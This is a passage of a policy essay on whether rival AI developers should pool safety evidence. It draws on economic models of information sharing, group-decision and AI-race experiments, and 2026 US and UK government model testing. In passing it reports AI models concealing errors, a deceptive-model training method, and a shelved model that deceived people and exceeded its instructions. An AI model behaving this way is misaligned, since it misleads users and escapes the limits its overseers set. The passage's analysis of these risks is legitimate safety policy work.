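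Leaders are thus tempted to understate danger and laggards to exaggerate it. A pooling body could counter this by asking for evidence that others can reproduce. If A had to hand over its test, B could run it on its own model. If that took one week instead of thirteen and A's gain shrank in proportion, from 4 to about 0.3, even a small penalty would outweigh the gain. This works less well against a developer that describes a real but minor problem as a grave one, because others could reproduce the result and still disagree about how serious it is.

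### What rivals choose to share

Economists have studied a related problem since the early 1980s. In their models, each firm has a private, imperfect estimate of something that affects profits, usually demand or production costs, and chooses whether to reveal it before competing. Most models let a firm withhold its estimate but not falsify it.

In these models, whether a firm gains by sharing its private information depends on the kind of competition. *Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) studies two firms that are unsure of the demand for their products. If the products are substitutes and the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each does best to conceal its demand estimate, whatever the other does. If they compete on price, each does best to share it. Both results reverse when the products are complements. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) likewise finds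 that when firms choose quantities under uncertain demand, nobody shares in the only equilibrium.

Raith (1996) showed that a few principles explain nearly all these results. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a survey by Currarini and Feri, explains them through two effects. Helping rivals understand your business always raises your expected profit, because they adapt to what you are going to do. Helping them understand their own business raises your profit when firms' choices tend to move in the same direction, as prices do, and lowers it when one firm's expansion makes the others contract, as happens when firms compete on quantity. In that second case, a firm that alone knows demand is strong can expand while the others don't, and it loses that advantage by telling them.

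Launching a model is more like choosing a quantity than choosing a price, since each developer gains when the other puts less on the market. *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) is therefore the closest parallel. It finds that firms competing on quantity fully reveal information about their own circumstances but nothing about circumstances they share. If this result applies to AI, developers would report hazards specific to their own models and conceal common ones, which is the reverse of the two-developer example.

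The difference arises because firms in Li's model choose a disclosure policy before they know what they will find. Revealing its costs raises a firm's profit on average, because rivals produce less when those costs turn out to be low, which is when the firm has most to sell. Developer A already knows that its result is bad, so it wants B to hear bad news that applies to both models but not bad news that applies only to A's. This suggests asking developers to commit to reporting before they run the tests, when they don't yet know whom the results will favour.

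Silence can also reveal a firm's results. If rivals know that a company has tested and could prove a good result, they will assume that silence means a bad one, so even companies with mediocre results disclose them. Currarini and Feri note that this process, known as unravelling, may fail when rivals are unsure whether the company has any information. AI developers differ a good deal in what they test for, so a company that reports nothing about a hazard may never have tested for it.

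### Reports that nobody can check

Much private evidence about AI is difficult to verify, especially staff judgements and incidents during training. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) describes what Ziv found in 1993 when he dropped the assumption that firms must tell the truth. In his model, two firms announce their production costs and then choose how much to make. Each firm wants to announce the lowest possible costs, whatever its real costs are, because a rival that expects an aggressive competitor will produce less. Both firms know this, so neither believes the other's announcement.

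Goltsman and Pavlov found that a neutral mediator can sometimes restore honest reporting. In their example, each of two firms has either low or high costs, and a low-cost firm always produces at full capacity. A high-cost firm is tempted to claim low costs. If the firms report privately to a mediator who makes an announcement only when both report high costs, a firm that lies never hears the announcement. Its lie leads its rival to produce less, but it must choose its own output without knowing what the rival will do.

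With a capacity of 0.9 and a 70% chance of low costs, a high-cost firm that tells the truth expects a profit of about 0.035 under either arrangement. Lying raises this to 0.069 when the firms announce their costs openly, but lowers it to 0.032 with the mediator. At this capacity, the mediator mechanism fails if the chance of low costs is below about 63%.

If a pool returned an ordinary count of "danger" findings, it would not discourage lying, because a developer that had falsely reported "safe" could correct for its own lie and still learn everyone else's results. To copy Goltsman and Pavlov's device, the pool would have to return less information to developers that reported "safe". The drawback is that a developer that honestly found nothing may be the one most in need of a warning.

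### Letting a rival repeat a failure

Developer A gained when B heard about the hazard because B then delayed too. Earlier in development, a company can instead gain when a rival doesn't know about a problem. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled two firms racing along a promising line of research that may turn out to be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end switches to a safer project without telling its rival, and has no competition there while the rival keeps working on the dead end.

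When a firm hides a failure, its rival repeats it. A firm that has heard nothing for a long time may also suspect that the other has found a dead end, and abandon a good line of research. In the 2013 working paper's drug development illustration, firms spend 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they share failures, and the cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million. Even when the safer project is worth only one dollar more than it costs, secrecy wastes 12% of the value the two firms could have created together, because telling the rival brings a firm nothing in return and so any gain is enough to keep it quiet.

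A training method that produces deceptive models would be a dead end of this sort. A company that abandons the method after months of work has little commercial reason to warn a competitor that is just starting to use it. The parallel is imperfect because the competitor might release a deceptive model without noticing the problem, and the scandal could hurt the whole industry.

Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report failures. Each firm deposits money with a mediator, and the first to report a dead end receives a payment from the other's deposit. The payments must be large enough that firms report at once and none takes a discovery to exploit it alone, but must also leave both firms willing to join. When the safer project offers a net return of $10 million, a payment of $4.7 million to the weaker firm or $1.8 million to the stronger one is enough, and the scheme recovers about $22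 million of lost value. The weaker firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor into the safer project.

A mediator is useful because information is hard to sell directly. A buyer can't judge a secret without learning it, and then has no reason to pay for it. But the scheme assumes that a firm can prove its failure, and Akcigit and Liu warn that the scheme depends on details of the model and is not a practical proposal. For AI, paying for every reported hazard would also reward false alarms unless someone reproduced each finding first.

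### Duties to disclose and the incentive to look

Requiring developers to report what they find could backfire. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that a company that must disclose bad results has less reason to run tests that might produce them.

Suppose a company would earn 16 from a product that tests have shown to be safe and 6 from one that tests have shown to be dangerous, and the two results are equally likely. If the company must disclose its results, customers assume that a silent company hasn't tested, and it earns 10. Testing would earn it 11 on average, so it will pay up to 1 for a test. If disclosure is voluntary, customers know that a silent company might be hiding a bad result, so it earns less, say 9. A company that tests can then publish a good result and earn 16, or hide a bad one and earn 9. That averages 12.5,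 so it will pay up to 3.5 for a test. If a test costs 2, the company will therefore run it only if it is free to hide the result.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. When companies are free to stay silent, however, customers benefit by hearing more good news, because companies still suppress the bad. That would be of little use to a pool set up to catch hazards. On the other hand, companies in the model cannot make a product safer after learning how dangerous it is. An AI developer can fix a hazard without disclosing it, so discouraging tests could do more damage than the model implies.

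In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell was more favourable to disclosure. He found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that sellers should have to disclose. If companies would otherwise test too much, it is harmless for a disclosure rule to discourage some testing, but nobody seems to think that AI developers test their models for danger too much.

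If a company must compensate everyone its product harms, whether or not it was careless, customers no longer care how risky the product is. A duty to disclose then doesn't reduce the company's sales, so it doesn't discourage testing. This would hold for AI only to the extent that victims could collect compensation, which seems doubtful for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

Two features of a pool reduce the problem. First, reports go to the pooling body and to rivals, so a bad result need not reduce sales if it stays confidential. Second, developers may share the same hazards. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that each firm sells a different product, to avoid what they called the distracting issue of one firm's disclosure affecting the others. When hazards are shared, that effect is the main issue. A developer that uncovers a shared hazard damages its rivals' prospects along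 with its own, so it loses less relative to them. But it can also leave the testing to its rivals and wait for their reports.

Regulators could require the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they point out that real requirements are limited. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for heavier ones. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule for AI could similarly require known tests for known dangers. It would be much harder to require the open-ended probing that finds new dangers, or to ensure that testers try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. Even a willing developer can fail at this, as Anthropic's early evaluations showed.

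Companies that choose their own tests may choose uninformative ones. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers decide what to test and what to disclose, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A pooling body that accepted whatever tests developers preferred might receive many passes and learn little about how close each model came to failing.

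The pooling body could also run the tests itself. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) compared a trade association that investigates its members' costs directly with one that collects and circulates members' findings. Direct investigation raised the firms' profits and could also benefit consumers. Circulating findings led firms to gather more information, in contrast to Polinsky and Shavell's result, because firms no longer had a reason to manipulate their early prices to mislead rivals. But circulation raised profits only when firms were initially very unsure of their costs. This gives some support for pooling evidence about new and poorly understood hazards, where uncertainty is greatest, though production costs are only loosely analogous to hazards.

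### Evidence of danger and evidence of capability

A pool could increase the danger by showing developers how close their rivals are. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first transformative AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. They were surprised to find that the danger increases as teams know more about one another's capabilities.

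In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalised the model and reached a more favourable result. Two states start with different levels of capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20.

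States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, since neither the leader nor the laggard gains much by reducing safety, while states that learn they are nearly even cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge of capabilities usually lowers the risk. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case of decisiveness, because the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German one, and that Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known the Germans would fail.

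Whether pooling capability results would be dangerous therefore depends on how decisive the race is. It probably isn't very decisive in an ordinary product market, where companies overtake each other every few weeks and the loser keeps most of its customers. It would become more so if a small lead could compound, for example because a better model speeds up work on the next one. Leading developers are also close together in the race, which is when learning the truth does the most harm in these models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence, gives another reason to withhold results. Certainty that the technology is achievable encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational under a wider range of conditions.

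None of these results counts against sharing evidence of danger as such. In the two-developer example, B delayed because it learned that its own model was hazardous, and knowing A's capabilities would have added nothing. But some evidence reveals both danger and capability. A report that a model can break into well-protected computer networks is a warning to other developers, but it may also show those who are behind what to aim for. Findings about behaviour and safeguards are easier to separate from information about capabilities. A pool could tell its members that models trained for long unsupervised tasks tend to conceal errors, and supply a test for this, without saying how well any of the models did the tasks.

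### Rules that these models favour

Direct testing by the pooling body has the broadest support. The body doesn't have to trust developers' reports, which avoids the problem Ziv identified, and testing doesn't depend on a company's willingness to hear bad news, which was Polinsky and Shavell's concern. Jeitschko and colleagues provide the nearest model of an association doing the work itself. But a body that tests finished models will miss most incidents and near misses during training, so it still needs honest reports of those.

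The case for giving results only to contributors comes from the literature on information exchange between rivals. In Gal-Or's model, firms can receive others' information without giving up their own, and they share nothing. *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby, 1988) models an exchange in which a firm that refuses to contribute receives nothing. Sharing then becomes an equilibrium that all the firms prefer, if their costs rise steeply enough as they expand.

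Currarini and Feri give a more general condition for when firms profit from pooling information about something that affects them all. For n firms, the similarity of their products must be below 2/(n + 1), on a scale where 1 means perfect substitutes. The limit is about 0.67 for two firms and 0.33 for five. Frontier models are probably more similar than the five-firm limit allows, so exclusion alone may not be enough to attract five developers. These market models also leave out the risk that a developer shut out of the pool will release a model with a hazard that the members know about.

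Penalties for concealment can supply some of the missing incentive to report, particularly for model-specific hazards. In the two-developer example, developer A earned 4 by hiding such a hazard and 1 by reporting it, so the expected penalty must exceed 3. If the body catches one concealment in five, the fine must exceed 15, which is two and a half times the profit from an ordinary launch. If it catches three in five, a fine above 5 is enough.

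Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, advise caution about both fines and policing. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces concealment but also discourages companies from testing, partly because outsiders think better of a silent company when inspectors have found nothing on it. A higher chance of detection can leave society worse off even when policing costs nothing. Penalties are therefore safer alongside required or direct testing, so that developers can't escape them by not testing. The paper also discusses clinical trial registries, which show that a company has begun a test. A registry of planned AI evaluations would let a pooling body ask for any unreported results.

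The most direct support for returning risk findings without capability details comes from Armstrong and colleagues' model, and from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, Emery-Xu and colleagues' results would support revealing capabilities too. A pooling body that can't tell how decisive the race is has reason to share risk findings first, since it can release capability results later but can't take them back.

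## Laboratory experiments on following others, sharing information and racing

In the models so far, people draw sensible conclusions from what others do and act on them. Experimenters have tested whether real people do this, using students and online volunteers who play for small sums of money.

### Copying and stubbornness

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had participants guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw a draw from the urn. They announced their guesses in turn, knowing the earlier guesses but not the draws behind them, and earned money for being right. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one rational.

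In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) ran long sequences of guesses and found that cascades didn't last. They formed, collapsed and formed again, and when a new cascade reversed the previous one, the new one was usually correct. Participants gave their own information too much weight, so eventually someone went against the crowd, and that choice gave later participants new information.

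Researchers disagree about how strong this stubbornness is. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments and found that the average participant goes against her own signal only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2 to 1. Someone who wanted to be right would do so at anything above even odds. When following others would have earned them more, participants did so only 44% of the time. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected in a comment that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' accuracy from the draws that happened to come up, whereas participants could reason only from the true accuracy, which they knew. Using the true figures and 30,683 decisions that largely overlap with Weizsäcker's, they found that people followed others 60% of the time when it paid, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought them. The threshold falls to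 about 1.6 to 1, which means people still favor their own evidence, but a good deal less than Weizsäcker estimated.

This stubbornness is useful in a long line because it breaks wrong cascades, but with five developers it may do more harm than good. Suppose the last three developers in the earlier example follow their own tests 40% of the time when they should copy. Each then has a 12% chance of releasing a hazardous system after the first two have held (a 30% chance of a wrong "safe" result, times 40%), and the chance that at least one developer releases it rises from 0.51 to about 0.67.

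The same habit could lead a developer to discount a pooled finding that contradicts its own tests. But participants in these experiments had to infer other people's information from their choices, and some of the reluctance to follow those choices may have been reasonable doubt about the reasoning behind them. A pool that passed on test results would remove that doubt.

### Groups that hold different facts

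Participants in cascade experiments can't talk to each other. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied groups that could, using a task psychologists now call a hidden profile. Each member knows some facts that the whole group knows and some that nobody else does. Each member's facts favour the wrong answer, and the group can identify the right one only if members share what they alone know.

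Students at Miami University read about three imaginary candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups everyone read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The experimenters also split up B's bad points, and in some groups C's too, so that these candidates looked better than they were. Between them, the members of every group had all the facts, and the experimenters warned everyone that fellow members might know things they did not.

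| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial facts, most favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial facts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion made almost no difference to the groups with partial facts. Seven of them chose A, and each of those had started with at least two members who preferred A. Stasser and Titus had expected members who disagreed about B and C to examine the facts more thoroughly, but they did no better. After the meeting, members of these groups remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which every member had read beforehand.

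Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows (an illustrative figure), a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already think. AI developers could easily do the same, since they run many similar tests but each has its own strange episodes from training. If the results of the similar tests look reassuring, safety staff from five companies may well spend most of a meeting discussing them.

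Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report its main effect sizes in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the amount of unique information that members brought out, and 0.25 with the share of the discussion they spent on it. Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of the variation in quality associated with each, about 31% and 6%. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, the same meta-analysis found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when they had to piece it together from what each member knew than when everyone knew everything.

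The correlations don't prove that sharing more facts causes better decisions, because groups that share more may also be better in other ways. Some experiments that Nicholson and colleagues review are stronger evidence on that point. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told some groups to exchange facts before saying which option they preferred, and 40% of these found the right answer, compared with 7% of groups that exchanged preferences first. This is a reason for a pooling body to collect test results before anyone says whether they plan to release. Making it clear who knew about what also helped, but making groups answerable to an outside audience didn't.

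Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of groups would fail even if their members shared all their information, because people judge new facts by whether they fit the view they already hold. This is a reason for the pooling body to combine the evidence itself instead of sending the raw findings to each developer to weigh against its own opinion.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the full explanation either. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that paid participants and gave them all the same goal. Most groups still chose an inferior option, mainly because people misremembered facts. Other members could correct someone's mistake about a fact they had all read, but not about a fact that only she had read. Developers can consult their records, so forgetting should matter less to them. But if a company overlooks an odd result in its own logs,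 its competitors can't point it out.

### Sharing among rivals

In most of these experiments, members had no reason to hide anything. Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, compared three-person groups whose members either cooperated or competed with each other. Competitors withheld more of the facts that only they knew, but there was no significant difference for facts that everyone knew. Competitors were also slower to give up their first opinion, and their groups made worse decisions.

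This result makes it harder to judge a pool by how much its members talk. Competing companies could exchange a lot of information they all already have and keep back the few facts that would change a decision. Sending specialists might not help either. Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013), in *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, told some participants that they were the group's experts. The label made them share more of their unique information when they were cooperating and less when they were competing.

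*Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared discussion groups with information markets, in which people trade on what they think the answer is and the price combines their views. Groups did better when members' interests agreed, and markets did better when they conflicted. Participants still trusted groups more to find the hidden answer. The result suggests that rival developers need a more structured way to share evidence than a meeting, although a market in the dangers of unreleased models would have obvious problems.

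The hidden-profile experiments strongly suggest that permission to share information is not enough. Stasser and Titus's students had permission, a common task and a warning that others might know more, but their groups still usually failed to choose the best candidate. Rival developers also have incentives to conceal evidence, which economists have modelled, so a pooling body would do better to ask for particular kinds of evidence in writing, including results that the developer thinks unimportant.

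### Racing for a prize

The experiments described so far leave out the pressure to launch first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of online volunteers in the role of companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each could earn a bonus of up to £5 on top of a £2 fee.

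In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

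A player who chose Unsafe in any round and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum therefore had a 30% chance of a setback. The rival's choices did not affect this risk.

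The table shows each player's expected earnings if both always made the same choice, and the share of Unsafe choices participants made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Units earned if both always choose Safe | Units earned if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. In the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe significantly more often. A separate task measured each participant's taste for gambling, which didn't predict how they raced.

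The payoffs may explain why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference. A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race under the 90% maximum, one Unsafe choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and gives the player an expected payoff of about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Under the 60% maximum, the expected payoff from one Unsafe choice is about 103. The incentive to edge ahead was therefore almost the same in both treatments, although two players who both keep acting on it move toward the poor outcomes in the third column.

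Players responded more to their rivals than to the maximum risk. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. For players who had just chosen Safe, the estimate is about 1.9. It drops to 1.3 in the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

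The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead, but this result is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounts for each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han say they found the effects of rivals and position by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed.

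They also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. At low risk, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 90% risk, the only stable strategy of the four they consider is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. This somewhat resembles Anthropic's commitment to match stricter measures when it can be confident that competitors are taking them. Copying requires seeing the opponent's moves. In the experiment, players could see their opponent's choices, progress and accumulated risk, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Since no treatment hid this information, the experiment can't show whether seeing it made players more or less careful.

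### Volunteers and companies

A £5 bonus is a poor stand-in for a launch worth billions. Large stakes might make a company reason more carefully or tempt it more to cut corners, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. A company also has a board that can question a decision before it takes effect, and lawyers who may insist on more testing or refuse to let outsiders see the results. The lawyers would probably be most cautious about findings that only their company has, which are the findings a pool needs most.

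For these reasons, it would be unwise to apply any of the percentages to AI developers, but the direction of the hidden-profile results is easier to trust. Students with no trade secrets and no fear of lawsuits failed to share the decisive facts, so companies that have both are unlikely to share them merely because they are allowed to. There is also some evidence from senior executives. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons watched executives choose a job candidate after gathering information for themselves. The executives also mentioned facts that several of them knew more than facts that only one of them knew, though apparently for different reasons than laboratory groups did.

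Developers or a pooling body might use AI agents to compare evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes how to set hidden-profile tasks for groups of such agents. It recommends tasks that agents with all the facts solve at least 80% of the time, and that agents with partial facts solve at most 20% of the time before discussion. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models repeat many of the human failures. Giving one agent all the files would avoid these failures, but each company would first have to hand over its files.

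### A race with a common hazard

None of these experiments directly tests pooling. Participants in the cascade experiments receive private signals but don't race, and members of the hidden-profile groups choose one answer together. In the race experiment, all players know the odds of a setback, so they have nothing to pool, and a setback harms only the player who takes the risk.

The missing experiment is a race in which players can pool signals about a common hazard. Five players could act as the developers in the earlier example, and all of them would lose money if any one released a dangerous product. Some groups would see only one another's releases, some would also see decisions to hold, and some could report their signals to a pool and learn the count before anyone decided. If people behaved as in the earlier model, a dangerous product would be released in 83% of races in the first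 set of groups, 51% in the second and 16% in the third.

Real players would probably miss those figures by a wide margin. Experimenters know what signal each player received, so they could tell whether a pool failed because players lied about their signals or because they ignored the pooled information. They could run one version in which players' reports are checked and another in which they are not. A further version could let players make a binding agreement to wait, with or without pooled signals, to separate the effect of sharing evidence from the effect of agreeing to delay.

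## What government testing has collected and passed on

Government testing is the closest thing so far to a trial of pooling. Since 2024, public institutes in the United States and Britain have examined new models from competing developers, often before release, so each institute has held private evidence about several rivals. The institutes have collected a good deal of this evidence but appear to have combined much less of it. Most of the publicly known findings went first to the company whose model the institute had tested and reached its competitors late.

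### American agreements with developers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It was to receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to each company. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

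Early on, the office published some results. In December 2024 it reported jointly with its British counterpart on OpenAI's o1 model. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested, which included Anthropic's. So the testers could already put rivals' models through the same test. But anyone could already use those other models, and the report came out about two weeks after OpenAI launched o1.

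NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

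NIST lists information-sharing and voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements. Its announcement doesn't specify how long before a launch CAISI gets a model, how it must protect what it learns, or whether it may tell one developer what it found in another's model. The announcement gives developers no reason to expect a warning based on a competitor's results.

Some of the 40 evaluations covered leading models that were still unreleased in May. Many of those models were probably just awaiting launch. But if a company had held one back because it was dangerous, CAISI may have known, while other companies saw only that no launch had happened. If the company had explained its reason, CAISI could have told the others that a model had been held back as dangerous. In the earlier five-developer example, just seeing such decisions made a hazardous release much less likely.

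### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, according to *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (Breaking Defense, 2026). Several agencies were to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The terms of access would protect confidentiality and intellectual property and limit how officials could use or disclose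 what they learned. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Officials may share their assessments of cyber capabilities "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That wording doesn't limit developers to results about their own models, so it seems to let officials share one developer's results with its rivals, though it doesn't require them to.

The order goes further for flaws in ordinary software. It created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate their search for flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. This is full pooling, because participants contribute findings and get something useful back. If models from three developers all find the same flaw in a widely used program, the clearinghouse can arrange one repair for everyone. But it deals with weaknesses in the software that models attack, and a developer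 deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about weaknesses in the models themselves. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse but had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

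The details made public are enough to show that the framework leaves out some safety problems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived people and exceeded its instructions, and a test of hacking ability would not necessarily have revealed either problem. Even if the NSA had shared every result with every developer, competitors might have learned nothing about the problems that stopped the launch.

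The framework makes a rival's release slightly more informative. If a participating company launches a model, government officials have presumably reviewed it without stopping the release. But competitors don't know the review criteria, so they can't tell whether the reviewers found no problems, found problems they could tolerate, or ran out of time.

### The end of CAISI's public reports

In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, when the Associated Press published an investigation that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US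 center for AI safety* (2026).

The same investigation, citing two former government officials who knew about the conversations, found that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits an earlier account from another outlet. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

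More changes may follow. At a meeting on 15 October, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter that gave it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which could include the behavioural hazards that the cyber framework omits. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but its leaders planned a system for developers to warn the government of incidents.

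The loss of CAISI's public reports matters more for pooling than CAISI's place in the government. A published report reaches every developer, including those that have no agreement with anyone. It usually comes too late to affect the launch it describes, but it can affect the next one. Since June, CAISI has had no public channel for its model reviews, and no public document describes a private channel for sharing them with a tested company's rivals.

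### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget about eight times the size of CAISI's, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers. It depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed that decision, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

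On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so OpenAI was evidently cooperating. But both models were already on sale when the report appeared, so it doesn't show whether AISI had regained access before release.

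Published results like these can alert developers to a hazard they share. A developer whose next model is about as capable as GPT-6 Astra now has outside confirmation of OpenAI's judgement that such models are dangerously good at hacking. But the results came out about three months after Astra's launch, which in 2026 was long enough for OpenAI to launch several more models.

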